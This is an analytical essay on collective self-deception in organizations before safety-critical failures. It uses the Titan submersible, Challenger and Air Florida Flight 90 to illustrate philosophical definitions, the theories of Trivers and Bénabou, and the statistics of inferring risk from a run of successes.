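# Collective self-deception in organizations before safety-critical failures

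## What collective self-deception is, and what a record of successes can prove

Collective self-deception is a false belief that members of a group share and maintain by the way they treat, pass on or withhold unwelcome evidence. Accident researchers use the idea to explain why organizations that run dangerous machines sometimes have information that would have warned them of a disaster and still judge themselves safe. The biologist Robert Trivers, in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), applied it to an air crash and to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the Challenger disaster without appealing to self-deception, arguing that honest people had grown used to a danger.

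A recent case on a smaller scale is the Titan, a carbon-fibre submersible in which the American company OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. On 15 July 2022, those aboard heard a loud bang as the Titan was surfacing from a dive. OceanGate did not inspect the hull thoroughly afterwards, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. The chief executive looked over the data from the hull's sensors and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens," according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). The Titan went down to the depth of the wreck twice more and came back both times. On 18 June 2023, on the first deep dive of the following season, the hull imploded and killed all five people aboard, including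 the chief executive.

### Lying, error, self-deception and strategic ignorance

A liar knows the truth and says otherwise. The US Coast Guard also investigated the Titan and found that OceanGate downplayed, ignored and even falsified safety information to protect its reputation and avoid scrutiny, according to NewsNation's *Titan submersible disaster was ‘preventable,’ Coast Guard says*. Whoever falsified the information presumably knew it was false.

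An honest error has no motive. In 2021 a Canadian marine security centre circulated a briefing note on OceanGate that listed the Titan as American-flagged, although the vessel had no flag. The note also credited the company with Titanic expeditions in 2018 and 2019 that it had planned but never made. Nobody at the centre had anything obvious to gain from either mistake.

Self-deception is holding a false belief because one wants it to be true, after receiving evidence against it and discounting that evidence. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, gives the example of a businesswoman who sees signs that her firm will fail, maintains that business is improving, and even takes out a loan. She believes what she tells the bank, so she is not lying, but her belief is not a simple mistake either, because she saw the signs and wanted them to mean something else.

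Strategic ignorance is people choosing not to find something out because knowing it would harm them or require them to act. For example, a manager might skip an inspection for fear that a bad result would ground the vehicle. OceanGate's failure to inspect its hull may be another example. The carbon-fibre cylinder was hard to examine, and the company would have had to spend time and money taking the vessel apart. A company that skips an inspection to avoid that expense may only be thrifty. The omission becomes strategic ignorance if somebody at OceanGate also preferred not to know the result, and the Canadian investigators do not claim that anyone did.

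### Two definitions of self-deception

Philosophers find self-deception puzzling because it doesn't seem to fit the obvious model, one person deceiving another. In that model the deceiver knows the truth and the victim does not, so a self-deceiver would have to believe and disbelieve the same thing, and fall for a trick while knowing how it worked.

In *Self-deception* (1979), the psychologists Gur and Sackeim counted a person as self-deceived only if he holds two contradictory beliefs at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware of it. To test for this, they played recorded voices to subjects and asked which were their own, while measuring the electrical response of their skin, which jumps when people hear themselves. Some subjects denied their own voice while their skin reacted to it. Subjects did this more after the experimenters made them feel bad about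 themselves, which suggested a motive.

Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, was not persuaded, because the skin may react to a voice at a lower threshold than the one at which a person forms any belief, conscious or not. Another team found similar skin responses to the voices of acquaintances, so perhaps the subjects registered only that the voice was familiar.

Mele's own account does not require a hidden belief or an intention to deceive. He proposes that a person enters self-deception in acquiring a belief if the belief is false, the person's motives bias how he treats the relevant data, this biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way, and the data he has better support the opposite belief. Mele considers these conditions jointly sufficient but does not require the last. Someone may gather evidence so selectively that it really does favour the false belief, and Mele would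 still call him self-deceived. Such cases overlap with strategic ignorance. To keep the two distinct, this report uses "self-deception" when the contrary evidence reached the person and "strategic ignorance" when it did not.

An experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, which Mele relies on, shows how people can treat evidence in a biased way without intending to deceive themselves. Seventy-five women and 86 men read the same article, which warned that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claimed link less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced than light consumers. When Kunda described the hazard as modest, the difference among the women disappeared. The women who consumed a lot of caffeine may have looked harder for the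 article's faults or read it less carefully, so we need not suppose that they first believed it and then talked themselves out of it.

Mele's definition is easier to apply to accidents because memos, recordings and testimony can show what evidence people had, what they wanted, and how they handled the evidence. These sources can seldom show that someone held a belief without being aware of it, and investigators cannot measure the skin response of a pilot who has died or of committee members at a meeting decades ago.

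### What "collective" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) distinguishes a group of similarly self-deceived individuals from a group that is self-deceived as a body. In the first kind of group, colleagues may all want the same thing to be true and discount the same evidence. This is more than a coincidence only if they help one another do it, as when someone shaken by bad news seeks out people who will make light of it. But an organization can also act on a belief that many of its members reject. NASA as an institution could hold that the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, were safe, even if most people who worked there did not think so. Trivers compares the leaders of such an organization to the conscious part of a mind. The unwelcome information exists elsewhere in the organization but does not reach them.

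This stretches the ordinary meaning of "self-deception" a good deal. If a warning never reached the leaders, they may be honestly mistaken, and so may the engineer who assumed that somebody had passed it on. It seems right to speak of self-deception only where a motive has interfered with communication between them, as when subordinates hold back bad news because they know it is unwelcome, or leaders arrange not to hear it. Without such a motive, the organization has a communication problem.

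### Four questions for an accident record

These distinctions yield a test for any particular case.

1. Did the warning arrive, and with whom?
2. Did the people who received it have a motive to dismiss it?
3. Did they judge unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence?
4. Did anyone's conduct betray that they knew?

If no warning arrived, the people in charge were ignorant, by accident or by choice. If a warning arrived and they had no motive to dismiss it, they probably made a mistake. If they had a motive and held bad news to a stricter standard than good news, they were self-deceived in Mele's sense. Conduct that shows they knew the truth, such as doctoring a log, is a sign of lying or of the unconscious second belief that Gur and Sackeim described.

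OceanGate's warnings included the bang and, on a dive four days later, abnormal readings from one of the hull's strain gauges. In January 2018 the director of marine operations had reported "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" in offcuts from an earlier hull, and the company dismissed him the same month. Money, time and a founder's attachment to his own design are sufficient motives for self-deception.

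OceanGate may have applied a double standard to its hull tests. Two one-third scale models of the hull had failed at 3,000 and 3,300 metres, short of the Titanic's depth of 3,800 metres. OceanGate discounted these failures because the carbon fibre in such small models is unusually wavy, and the Canadian investigators agree that nobody could draw useful conclusions from them. The full-size hull then survived four pressure tests. The company did not look for a comparable reason to doubt this result, although four tests could not show how many dives the hull would withstand.

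The evidence on conduct is mixed. Falsified safety information suggests that somebody knew something was wrong, but the chief executive piloted the last dive himself, which he would hardly have done if he had known the hull was failing. The remark about diving again to see what happens fits suspicion better than knowledge. Mele warns against confusing the two, since a husband may believe that his wife is faithful, suspect that she is not, and behave oddly as a result, without secretly believing that she is having an affair.

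The official investigators describe the company's state of mind differently. The NTSB concluded that OceanGate was "unaware" of the damage because its analysis of the sensor data was flawed, which sounds like honest error. The Coast Guard found that the chief executive ignored safety warnings, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. These findings can both be right. If the chief executive stayed unaware because he ignored the warnings, and ignored them because he wanted to keep diving, then he was self-deceived. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada emphasized confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already thinks. Because that tendency can operate without any motive, the case for self-deception at OceanGate is good but not conclusive.

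Evidence from accident reports is subject to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. An investigator of the Titan starts from the wreckage and works back to the bang. In July 2022, the bang was one signal among many. Other dives had also produced major acoustic events, and the acoustic sensors picked up noises unrelated to the hull. Even with debris and a laboratory to examine it in, the Canadian investigators could not determine whether the bang was related to the abnormal readings four days later.

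The choice of cases makes this worse. A company that dismisses a bang and has no deaths will not usually face an inquiry, so there is no count of how often similar warnings came to nothing. Trivers concedes that, because people study disasters in retrospect, the evidence connecting them to self-deception is "not yet scientific". A partial remedy is to judge people by the information they had at the time, which very often included a run of successes.

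### What 24 safe flights prove

The space shuttle flew 24 times without a loss before Challenger broke up in January 1986. Suppose that every flight has the same chance *p* of disaster, independently of the others. Then the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^24, which is 98 percent if *p* is one in a thousand, 79 percent if it is one in a hundred, and 29 percent if it is one in twenty. So 24 successes are weak evidence about whether a vehicle fails once in a thousand flights or once in a hundred.

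To find the largest risk that the record leaves open, statisticians conventionally look for the value of *p* at which so clean a record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

Twenty-four flights without a loss are thus still compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a true failure chance of up to about 12 percent per flight, or more than one flight in nine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After *n* operations without one, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, provided that *n* is above 30. For 24 flights the shortcut gives 12.5 percent, which is slightly too high, so the exact formula is better here. Lowering the limit to one in a hundred would take 299 flights without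 a loss, and lowering it to one in a thousand would take about 3,000.

OceanGate could learn little from diving again. By the same formula, the upper limit on the chance of failure per dive after two safe dives to full depth is 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 78 percent. A hull with a three-in-four chance of imploding on each dive would still survive two dives one time in sixteen.

The 12 percent figure is a deliberately pessimistic upper limit on the shuttle's risk, not an estimate of the real risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits in one calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises being "candid" rather than "conservative" and starting from everything one knows. For a vehicle, that would include test results, the history of similar machines, and any damage that inspectors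 find when it returns. A tally of losses alone leaves all of that out, and the dive that ended with the bang counts as a success in it.

The limit also holds only if the flights are alike. The formula multiplies the same (1 − *p*) by itself 24 times, so it doesn't apply to a flight with a different *p*. Twenty-four landings in calm air, for example, put no limit on the danger of landing in a storm. Wear is a more insidious problem because each success can make the next one less likely. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada judged that the Titan's cylinder probably failed progressively, as damage built up from dive to dive. The cylinder could have used more than 82 percent of its fatigue life before the final descent, based on the lowest strength that the board's laboratory measured in an offcut. If a hull can withstand exactly 24 dives and breaks on the 25th, the formula gives an upper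 limit of 12 percent for the risk of a dive that is certain to kill everyone aboard. The normal way to find such a breaking point is to put full-size hulls through hundreds or even thousands of pressure cycles, but OceanGate had put its hull through four.

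## Why people and organizations might deceive themselves

People who read too much into a run of safe flights may only have miscalculated the risk. To count as self-deceived, they also need a motive, which is not obvious when a false belief about the machine could get people killed. Trivers argues that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. The economist Roland Bénabou (2012), in *Groupthink*, argues that people ignore bad news because living with dread is unpleasant, and that in some groups each member's denial makes the truth more unpleasant for the rest.

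### Trivers's theory

Natural selection makes a trait more common if those who carry it leave more surviving offspring. Human eyes and ears are accurate, presumably because accurate information helped our ancestors survive. Yet people forget, rationalize or deny much of what they perceive. Trivers writes in *Deceit and Self-Deception* that "we seek out information and then act to destroy it". An animal that lived alone would gain little from this, so Trivers looked for the benefit in dealings between animals.

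The argument in his 2000 paper runs as follows.

1. Deception can pay. Individuals who are not perfectly related have different interests, and one who deceives another may leave more offspring as a result.
2. Detection is costly. Among other animals, as among people, those who catch a deceiver often turn hostile.
3. Conscious liars give themselves away. Lying about something that matters is stressful, and the stress shows in the eyes, the voice and the sweat on the palms.
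4. A person who does not know that he is lying feels no such stress. Selection may therefore favour keeping the falsehood in the conscious mind, which other people observe, and the truth in the unconscious, where they cannot easily find it.

In this picture, the self-deceiver holds the true belief and the false one at the same time, as Gur and Sackeim's definition requires. A nerve signal takes about 20 milliseconds to reach the brain but about 500 to register in consciousness, and Trivers thinks this gives the brain ample time to alter the information first. The delay makes his mechanism possible, but it is not evidence that the brain uses the delay this way.

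Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add two more advantages. Lying is mentally taxing, and a person who believes his own story avoids most of the effort. If others discover the deception anyway, they may punish him less, because he can honestly say that he meant no harm. They also argue that people who overrate themselves show more confidence than they have earned, which brings social rewards even when they have no particular lie to protect.

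Trivers offers himself as an example. For at least 40 years he has pocketed other people's pens, chalk and lighters without noticing, and he once took a school principal's keys from the desk between them while handing the man some money. Because he is unaware of the theft, he can act surprised if anyone challenges him. But he also pockets his own chalk while lecturing and then has none to write with, so the habit looks much like absent-mindedness. His theory depends on the claim that people who believe their own falsehoods persuade others better than liars do. Experiments can test that claim, and we would need evidence for it to favour his explanation over absent-mindedness.

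### From a mind to an organization

Trivers extends the theory to organizations, using NASA as his example. His history of the agency comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In the 1960s American society wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the moon and paid NASA to do it. The agency had no need to mislead anyone about its purpose. Its engineers could design the moon vehicle from the bottom up, trying several alternatives at each step.

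After the Moon landings, NASA was a five-billion-dollar bureaucracy with no work to do, and it needed a new project it could sell to Congress and the public. In Feynman's account, NASA chose crewed flight partly because it was expensive and glamorous. It presented a reusable shuttle as cheap, although the shuttle turned out to cost more than building a new vehicle for each flight. Managers fixed the design from the top down to suit these aims, so when a component such as the O-rings caused problems, engineers knew little about it and had few alternatives. NASA played the problems down. The people at the top did not want to know the facts about safety, and the safety unit produced rationalizations for them.

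Trivers concludes from this history that an organization's relationship with outsiders generally determines how it arranges information internally. An organization with nothing to hide can store what it knows logically and coherently, while one that has to deceive society will store it in a biased way so that the people who represent it can speak with conviction. The accurate information remains in parts of the organization that its leaders do not consult. Trivers's chief example is the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch.

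The contrast between the two decades fits the rule, but it comes from a single agency, and the politics, the budget and the spacecraft changed along with the need to sell. Trivers also counts the 1960s as a success, but a fire during a launch-pad test in January 1967 killed three Apollo astronauts, so an agency with society's full support could still miss a lethal hazard.

His observation about who suffered from the shuttle's failure is more persuasive. The astronauts died, while the upper ranks of NASA, and perhaps everyone there except the dead, may have benefited overall, since they kept their jobs and their programme. In the later book he argues that people generally tend to keep the benefits of their self-deception while others suffer a disproportionate share of the harm. In *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, he told Gareth Cook that self-deception must have helped individuals in the past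 but that its total effect on a group may be negative. If he is right, an organization may keep deceiving itself after a disaster, because the people best placed to change its habits are not the ones who suffered most from them.

The people who benefit from self-deception are often not the ones it puts at risk, but there are exceptions. OceanGate's chief executive died with his passengers, and an airline pilot usually faces the same risks as everyone else on board. To explain such cases, Trivers has to suppose that a casual attitude to reality helps in many small matters before it proves fatal in a large one, as he suggests happened with the captain of Air Florida Flight 90.

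A deeper problem with the analogy is that natural selection acts on individuals and their genes, and organizations like NASA do not reproduce. Trivers himself rejects the idea that selection favours whatever is good for a group. Something else must therefore produce and sustain self-deception in an agency or a firm, but he does not identify it.

Promotion might explain how an organization comes to deceive itself. If evolution gave people some talent for believing what they need to say, an official who sincerely thinks the shuttle is safe will probably be a better witness before Congress than one who has just read the engineers' memos. An agency that rewards good witnesses will then fill its upper ranks with believers. In that case, the organization's self-deception is the combined self-deception of many individuals and not a special trait of the organization.

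Competition for money could have a similar effect on firms. If customers give contracts to whoever promises most confidently, confident firms will drive cautious ones out of business. This resembles natural selection only if a firm's habits outlast its staff and it has enough rivals for selection to matter. Contractors might meet these conditions, but NASA did not, because it had hardly any domestic rivals.

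Leaders might also bring the arrangement about on purpose, through strategic ignorance, which needs no selection of any kind.

Not all the advantages of self-deception carry over from a person to an organization. Believing a falsehood can spare a person the physical signs of lying, such as sweating, but in an organization this benefit applies only to the people who speak for it. Ignorance as an excuse carries over very well, since a director who never received a memo can truthfully say so. However, an organization that keeps the truth in a lower department hides it less securely than a person who keeps it in the unconscious, because an inquiry can demand the department's files.

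### Pinker's objection

In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) accepts that an arms race between liars and lie-detectors could have produced self-deception. But he complains that psychologists, occasionally including von Hippel and Trivers, apply the theory far too broadly.

Pinker first argues that self-deception requires a system with two representations of the same thing, one accurate and one systematically inaccurate, in which the part that has the accurate one controls what the other part learns. An error or bias alone does not qualify. An inaccurate thermostat is not deceiving itself, even if its owner sets it higher to compensate. Many of the standard examples of self-deception do not meet Pinker's condition. Trivers reports that 94 percent of professors place themselves in the top half of their profession. At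 least 44 percent must be wrong, but this does not show that they also hold a more accurate ranking.

Pinker's second point is that changing a decision rule is better than distorting a belief, because other decisions depend on the same belief. Suppose that someone checks a thermometer every morning and ends up dressing too warmly. He would do better to change his rule about when to put on a sweater than to alter the thermometer so that it reads five degrees high. On a night when the temperature is really 30 degrees Fahrenheit, the altered thermometer will read 35, and he will leave his potted plants outside to freeze. Similarly, a person who would do well to accept a venture with a 35 percent chance of success can act on those odds without believing that the chance is 70 percent.

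If other people will back a venture only when its promoter seems sure of it, a sincere false belief might help him in a way that a lower threshold for acting will not. Pinker's argument therefore counts less against Trivers's account of NASA than against many of Trivers's other examples. An agency that only wanted to be bold could have kept an honest estimate of the shuttle's risk and flown anyway. A false estimate was useful only if someone outside the agency would have refused to accept the honest one.

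The psychologist Robert Kurzban (2012), reviewing the American edition of Trivers's book, *The Folly of Fools*, concludes that the Flight 90 captain was certainly too optimistic about the ice on his wings but not obviously self-deceived, because his optimism could not have helped him by deceiving anyone else. Kurzban also finds it odd that a book arguing for the advantages of self-deception is so largely about the harm it does. To reconcile the two, he suggests that a readiness to adopt false beliefs may have been advantageous in ancestral conditions but may be harmful in modern ones.

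Von Hippel and Trivers replied to Pinker and their other critics in *Reflections on self-deception* (2011), and concluded that none of the objections called for a major change to the theory. They had already proposed that one self can be both deceiver and deceived because the mind keeps conscious memories and attitudes partly separate from unconscious ones, and automatic processes partly separate from controlled ones. Trivers also does not require a self-deceiver to store both the truth and the falsehood. His book, as quoted by Kurzban, defines self-deception as keeping true information out of consciousness, with the truth held unconsciously "if held at all", so a person who never stores the truth can still be self-deceived.

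Dropping the requirement of a hidden true belief brings Trivers close to Mele, who does not require one either. Trivers's kind of self-deception then differs from plain optimism only in its effect on an audience. An accident record may therefore show that managers were self-deceived in Mele's sense without supporting Trivers's explanation, which also requires that the managers' belief helped persuade an outsider.

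### Bénabou's model of denial

Bénabou needs neither an audience nor an evolutionary history. He imagines a group of people engaged in a joint project. Each decides whether to go on working, which costs effort *c*, and each eventually receives

*U* = *θ*[*αe* + (1 − *α*)*E*],

where *e* is 1 if he works and 0 if he does not, and *E* is the average effort of the others. The number *α* is the share of his payoff that depends on his own effort, so 1 − *α* measures how far his fate is in other people's hands. The value of the project, *θ*, is either high (*θ*H) or low (*θ*L). A low value may be negative, in which case work on the project does harm and everyone would do better to stop.

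Before they choose, all members see the same signal, which is good news with probability *q* and bad news otherwise. They then wait for the outcome, feeling pleasure or dread at the prospect. Bénabou sets this feeling equal to *s* times the payoff that the person expects. If *s* were zero, nobody in the model would have any reason to prefer a hopeful belief to a true one.

A member who sees bad news can face it, stop working and live with a gloomy prospect. Or he can deny it by explaining it away, not thinking about it or forgetting it, and keep working in good spirits, which makes the outcome worse. In Bénabou's model, however, people cannot believe whatever they like. Someone who knows that he always suppresses bad news cannot fully trust his own good impression, so he is exactly as confident as he was before any news came, with a probability of *q* that all is well.

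Suppose Ann and Ben are the only two members. In this invented example, a good project is worth 10 and a bad one −10, the chance of good news is 90 percent, effort lowers a member's payoff by 1, *α* and *s* are both one half, and people count future payoffs in full. The news is bad, and Ann's payoffs depend on how both of them respond to it.

| Ben | Ann | Ann's effort | Ann's hope or dread | Ann's final result | Total |
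|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| faces the truth | faces the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| faces the truth | denies it | −1 | +5 | −5 | −1 |
| denies it | faces the truth | 0 | −2.5 | −5 | −7.5 |
| denies it | denies it | −1 | +4 | −10 | −7 |

If Ben faces the truth, Ann should do the same, because 0 is better than −1. If Ben denies it, she does better to deny it too, because −7 is better than −7.5. (Her hope is worth 5 in the second row because a habitual realist who slips once trusts her good impression completely and expects 10. In the last row denial is her habit, so she expects only 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.)

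Ann loses 1 in effort and 5 in extra damage through denial whatever Ben does, but the emotional benefit depends on him. When Ben is a realist, the truth is neutral, and denial lifts her mood from 0 to 5, which is less than the 6 she loses. When Ben is in denial, he does damage that she cannot prevent, so the truth is frightening. Denial then lifts her mood from −2.5 to 4, a gain of 6.5, which is more than she loses.

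Ben is in the same position as Ann, so the pair can settle into either shared denial or shared realism. Each is 7 worse off under shared denial, but neither gains by becoming a realist alone, because a realist whose colleague is in denial does worst of all.

The general condition for both habits to be possible, over some range of *s*, is

(1 − *q*)(*θ*H − *θ*L) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*L).

The left side is small when bad news seemed unlikely beforehand. The right side is the damage that other people's misplaced effort does to a member. With Ann and Ben's numbers the condition is 2 < 5, and both habits can last if *s* lies between about 0.46 and 0.6. Below that range the two always face the truth, and above it they always deny it. Bénabou infers that collective denial most threatens ventures that use new and complex technology, are usually profitable and carry a small chance of disaster, especially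 if the people involved cannot easily leave. A space programme fits this description well.

Denial is contagious only if *θ*L is negative. When a project is still worth something after bad news, as when a losing sports team would still gain from trying hard, other people's excessive optimism helps each member. It makes the bad news less bad and easier to accept, which discourages further denial. Bénabou calls this group morale and reserves "groupthink" for the harmful kind. He calls the rule that covers both the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

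He also builds a version of the model in which people choose whether to learn the news. They avoid it because they prefer to leave uncertainty unresolved, rather than because they dread an outcome they already half know. Other people's ignorance raises the risks each member faces, which makes finding out more frightening, so strategic ignorance spreads in much the same way as denial.

When a manager's mistakes can put workers out of a job but workers' mistakes hardly affect the manager, the workers have much more reason to adapt to the manager's attitude than the manager has to adapt to theirs. Both realism and denial therefore tend to spread down the hierarchy.

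The model also explains why a group might want to protect dissenters and later refuse to hear them. If Ann and Ben are realists, good news is worth 14 to each of them. If they are habitual deniers, it is worth only 13, because they can never be sure that they have not suppressed a warning. Averaged over good and bad news, realism is worth 12.6 and denial 11. Before any news arrives, both would therefore agree to protect anyone who might bring a warning. Once they have ignored the bad news and done the work, a messenger can only spoil their hopes, so they no longer want to hear him. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the Greek prophetess whom nobody believed, and recommends that organizations protect whistle-blowers in advance. People have less to gain from denying bad news if they expect it to resurface anyway.

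All this shows that contagious denial is possible among people who respond sensibly to their own feelings, but not that it happened in any particular agency. Nobody has measured *s* for a committee of launch managers, and the model does not predict which habit a group will adopt in the range where both can last. Bénabou acknowledged that there was still no formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and relied instead on case histories and official inquiries.

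### Where the two theories disagree

Trivers's theory implies that false beliefs should be more common when there are outsiders to persuade. In Bénabou's model, people deny bad news even when they act alone and anonymously, as long as they care about the outcome and cannot stop others from making it worse.

Some of the evidence that Bénabou collects comes from private decisions of this sort. Cheng and colleagues found that mid-level managers in the American mortgage-securities business were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the housing bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell when prices fell. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in company stock. They could have moved the money at almost any time, but most never did. People who were lying to customers,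 or only agreeing to please a boss, would have protected their own savings.

This evidence counts heavily against lying as the whole explanation, but it does less to distinguish Trivers's theory from Bénabou's. A mortgage manager who came to believe that prices would rise because the belief helped him sell securities would still believe it when he went house-hunting. A test between the theories would have to vary the audience while holding the person's own stake constant.

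The theories also disagree about how a shared fate affects self-deception. Trivers, following the anthropologist Richard Wrangham, expects people with common interests to correct one another, because each has reason to listen to what the others think. By that reasoning, self-deception should be worst where the harm falls on outsiders. Bénabou argues that a common fate makes harmful denial contagious, while people who would not be affected by the disaster have nothing to dread and so no need for denial. The two views are somewhat closer when the members of a group are all wrong in the same direction, because Trivers agrees that they will then reinforce each other and may even take silence for support.

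An investigator might also look at who in the organization recognized the danger. If Trivers is right, subordinates should remain aware of it, but their warning should not reach the leaders. Bénabou assumes that everyone received the warning, and expects subordinates whose livelihoods depend on the leaders to adopt the leaders' view. Worried memos from the lower ranks therefore fit Trivers better, while optimism at every level after a plain warning fits Bénabou better.

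Their accounts of the remote past also differ, although Bénabou's model does not rely on his. He suggests that a companion's optimism helped in hunting, farming and most other group activities in human history, so a liking for hopeful beliefs was an advantage. Modern technology and finance have raised the stakes and made the same liking dangerous. This agrees with Kurzban's suggestion that minds misfire in modern conditions, and it does not require that people ever deceived one another.

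NASA is a poor case for choosing between the theories, because its managers had both motives. They had to convince Congress, and their careers depended on a shuttle programme that none of them could make safe alone. An airliner's cockpit is a simpler case, because the two pilots face the same danger and have no outsider to convince during take-off. Denial could spread from one pilot to the other in the way Bénabou describes, but Trivers would have to explain whom a pilot's false belief could have helped to deceive.

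## Air crashes and what Trivers read in the cockpit recordings

On 13 January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90, a Boeing 737 bound for Florida, took off from Washington National Airport in a snowstorm, hit a bridge and fell into the frozen Potomac River. Seventy-four of the 79 people aboard died, as did four people in vehicles on the bridge. Later that year Trivers published an analysis of the crash with Huey P. Newton, a cofounder of the Black Panthers. They concluded that the main cause was self-deception, chiefly the captain's. Most of their evidence came from a recording of the last half hour of conversation in the cockpit.

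### Fifty minutes in the snow

Ground staff finished de-icing Air Florida Flight 90 at 15:10, according to the NTSB's *Air Florida, Inc., Boeing 737-222, N62AF, Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982). The temperature was 24 degrees Fahrenheit and snow kept falling. A tug could not grip the icy ground well enough to push the plane back from the gate, so the crew ran the engines in reverse to help, against the tug operator's advice and warnings in their own manuals. The plane did not move, and the reverse thrust may have thrown slush onto the wings. A second tug pushed the plane back at 15:35. Sixteen aircraft were already waiting to leave, and the controller did not clear Flight 90 for take-off until 15:59.

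The engines had their own anti-ice system, which blew warm air over a pressure probe in the inlet. When the first officer read "anti-ice" from the checklist, the captain answered "off". Some investigators who listened to the tape were unsure he said "off", but the FBI's audio laboratory confirmed it.

With the system off, ice blocked the probe and the main thrust gauges gave false readings. These gauges show the engine pressure ratio, the pressure at the back of the engine divided by the pressure at the inlet. A blocked probe registers too low an inlet pressure, which makes the displayed ratio too high. The crew set the engines so that the gauges read 2.04, the correct figure for take-off, but the true ratio was 1.70. Each engine was producing about 10,750 pounds of thrust, roughly a quarter less than the gauges indicated. In *An Accident of History*, the historian Galison describes how Boeing's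 engineers reproduced the error by taping over the probe on a similar engine.

The captain, Larry Wheaton, was 34. The first officer, or copilot, Roger Pettit, was 31 and was flying the plane on this leg, as first officers routinely do. At 15:59:58, as the plane gathered speed, Pettit said, "God, look at that thing." Four seconds later he said that it didn't seem right, and he repeated this three seconds after that. At 16:00:09 Wheaton replied, "Yes it is, there's eighty," apparently referring to their speed in knots. Pettit disagreed at once, but nine seconds later he said, "Ah, maybe it is." Wheaton called out 120 knots, and Pettit said, "I don't know."

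At 16:00:31 Wheaton called V1, the speed after which a crew is normally committed to taking off. The plane left the ground with its nose too high. At 16:00:39 the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, began to sound and did not stop. Wheaton urged Pettit to push the nose forward and "just barely climb". At 16:01:00 Pettit said, "Larry, we're going down, Larry." Wheaton answered, "I know it," and the plane hit the bridge.

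The NTSB calculated that the crew could have stopped the plane safely on the runway from any speed up to 120 knots, which it reached about 27 seconds after Pettit's first remark. Even after the stall warning began, immediate full thrust would probably have saved them. The board thought neither the low thrust nor the snow on the wings alone would have brought the plane down.

### Trivers and Newton's interpretation

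Trivers and Newton (1982), in *The Crash of Flight 90*, describe Wheaton, the captain, as the self-deceiver and Pettit as realistic but not strong enough to resist him. Pettit does almost all the talking while the take-off can still be stopped. He comments on the instruments three times before Wheaton responds, and Wheaton then explains the problem away. After V1, Pettit is nearly silent, and Wheaton, who until then has offered only routine information, begins to reason about how to keep the plane in the air.

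Trivers and Newton find the same contrast earlier in the recording. When the two men checked the wings, Wheaton said he had "a little" on his side, while Pettit reported a quarter to half an inch. Seven minutes before take-off, Pettit complained that de-icing was a losing battle and gave "a false sense of security". Wheaton answered that it satisfied the Feds. The men then discussed how airports should de-ice planes just before take-off. Trivers and Newton call this a fantasy because the men were imagining a second de-icing instead of asking for one. Air Florida's chief 737 pilot had told crews the previous September that long delays in freezing precipitation might require another de-icing.

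To explain why Pettit gave way, Trivers and Newton note that he repeatedly deferred to Wheaton's greater experience. They also speculate that a copilot who balks at bad weather risks becoming known as a "chicken".

Trivers and Newton begin their explanation of the captain's behaviour with animals that size each other up before a fight. An animal may frighten off an evenly matched rival by appearing more confident than it should be, but bluffing achieves little against a much stronger opponent. They imagine that Wheaton had often benefited from a falsely positive front, and that many small successes had taught him that skill and overconfidence would always be enough, although confidence has no effect on ice.

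The article had little influence. *A field study of con games* (2014), an essay in the history of science, cites the article's "muted legacy" as an example of how hard it can be for scientists to find a receptive audience.

Pettit was less consistently realistic than Trivers and Newton suggest. They omit his remark that snow on the wingtips didn't matter because the plane would "shuck all that other stuff" as it gained speed. They also omit an exchange 11 minutes before take-off, in which he noticed a difference between the left and right engines and put it down to hot exhaust from the plane ahead. The NTSB thinks he was looking at the thrust gauges while ice was forming on a probe. If so, Pettit himself explained away the first sign of the fault.

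Trivers and Newton's description of Wheaton is also doubtful. They blame the use of reverse thrust on the casual attitude of an "airplane jock", and say that he and Pettit had both been military pilots. People who had flown with Wheaton described him to the NTSB as quiet, and the board mentions a military background only for Pettit.

### Inexperience, unclear instruments and rank

The NTSB listed the crew's limited experience of winter flying as a contributing cause. Wheaton had made only eight take-offs or landings in freezing, wet weather as a 737 captain, and Pettit had made two since joining the airline. Air Florida had grown quickly and was promoting first officers to captain after about two years, while captains at the major airlines had averaged 14 years in junior positions. Wheaton had also failed a check in 1981, partly because he did not know enough about the aircraft's systems,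 but he passed a second one three days later. If he did not understand what a frozen probe would do to the thrust gauge, he trusted the gauge out of ignorance. The NTSB suspected that many other pilots underestimated the effect of a little snow on a wing.

The instruments were confusing. Pilots learn to detect engine trouble by comparing one engine with the other, and here both showed the same wrong figure. Other dials would have read low, but crews were not required to work out beforehand what those dials should show. Air Florida instructed pilots in its manual to reject a take-off for an engine failure, a fire or a warning horn, but had no written procedure for other anomalies. The NTSB sympathized with the difficulty but held that a captain does not need to diagnose a problem before stopping. Some crews with frozen probes had noticed the other dials and stopped, but at least one had carried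 on and discovered the fault only when the plane climbed badly, so a crew could miss it without deceiving themselves.

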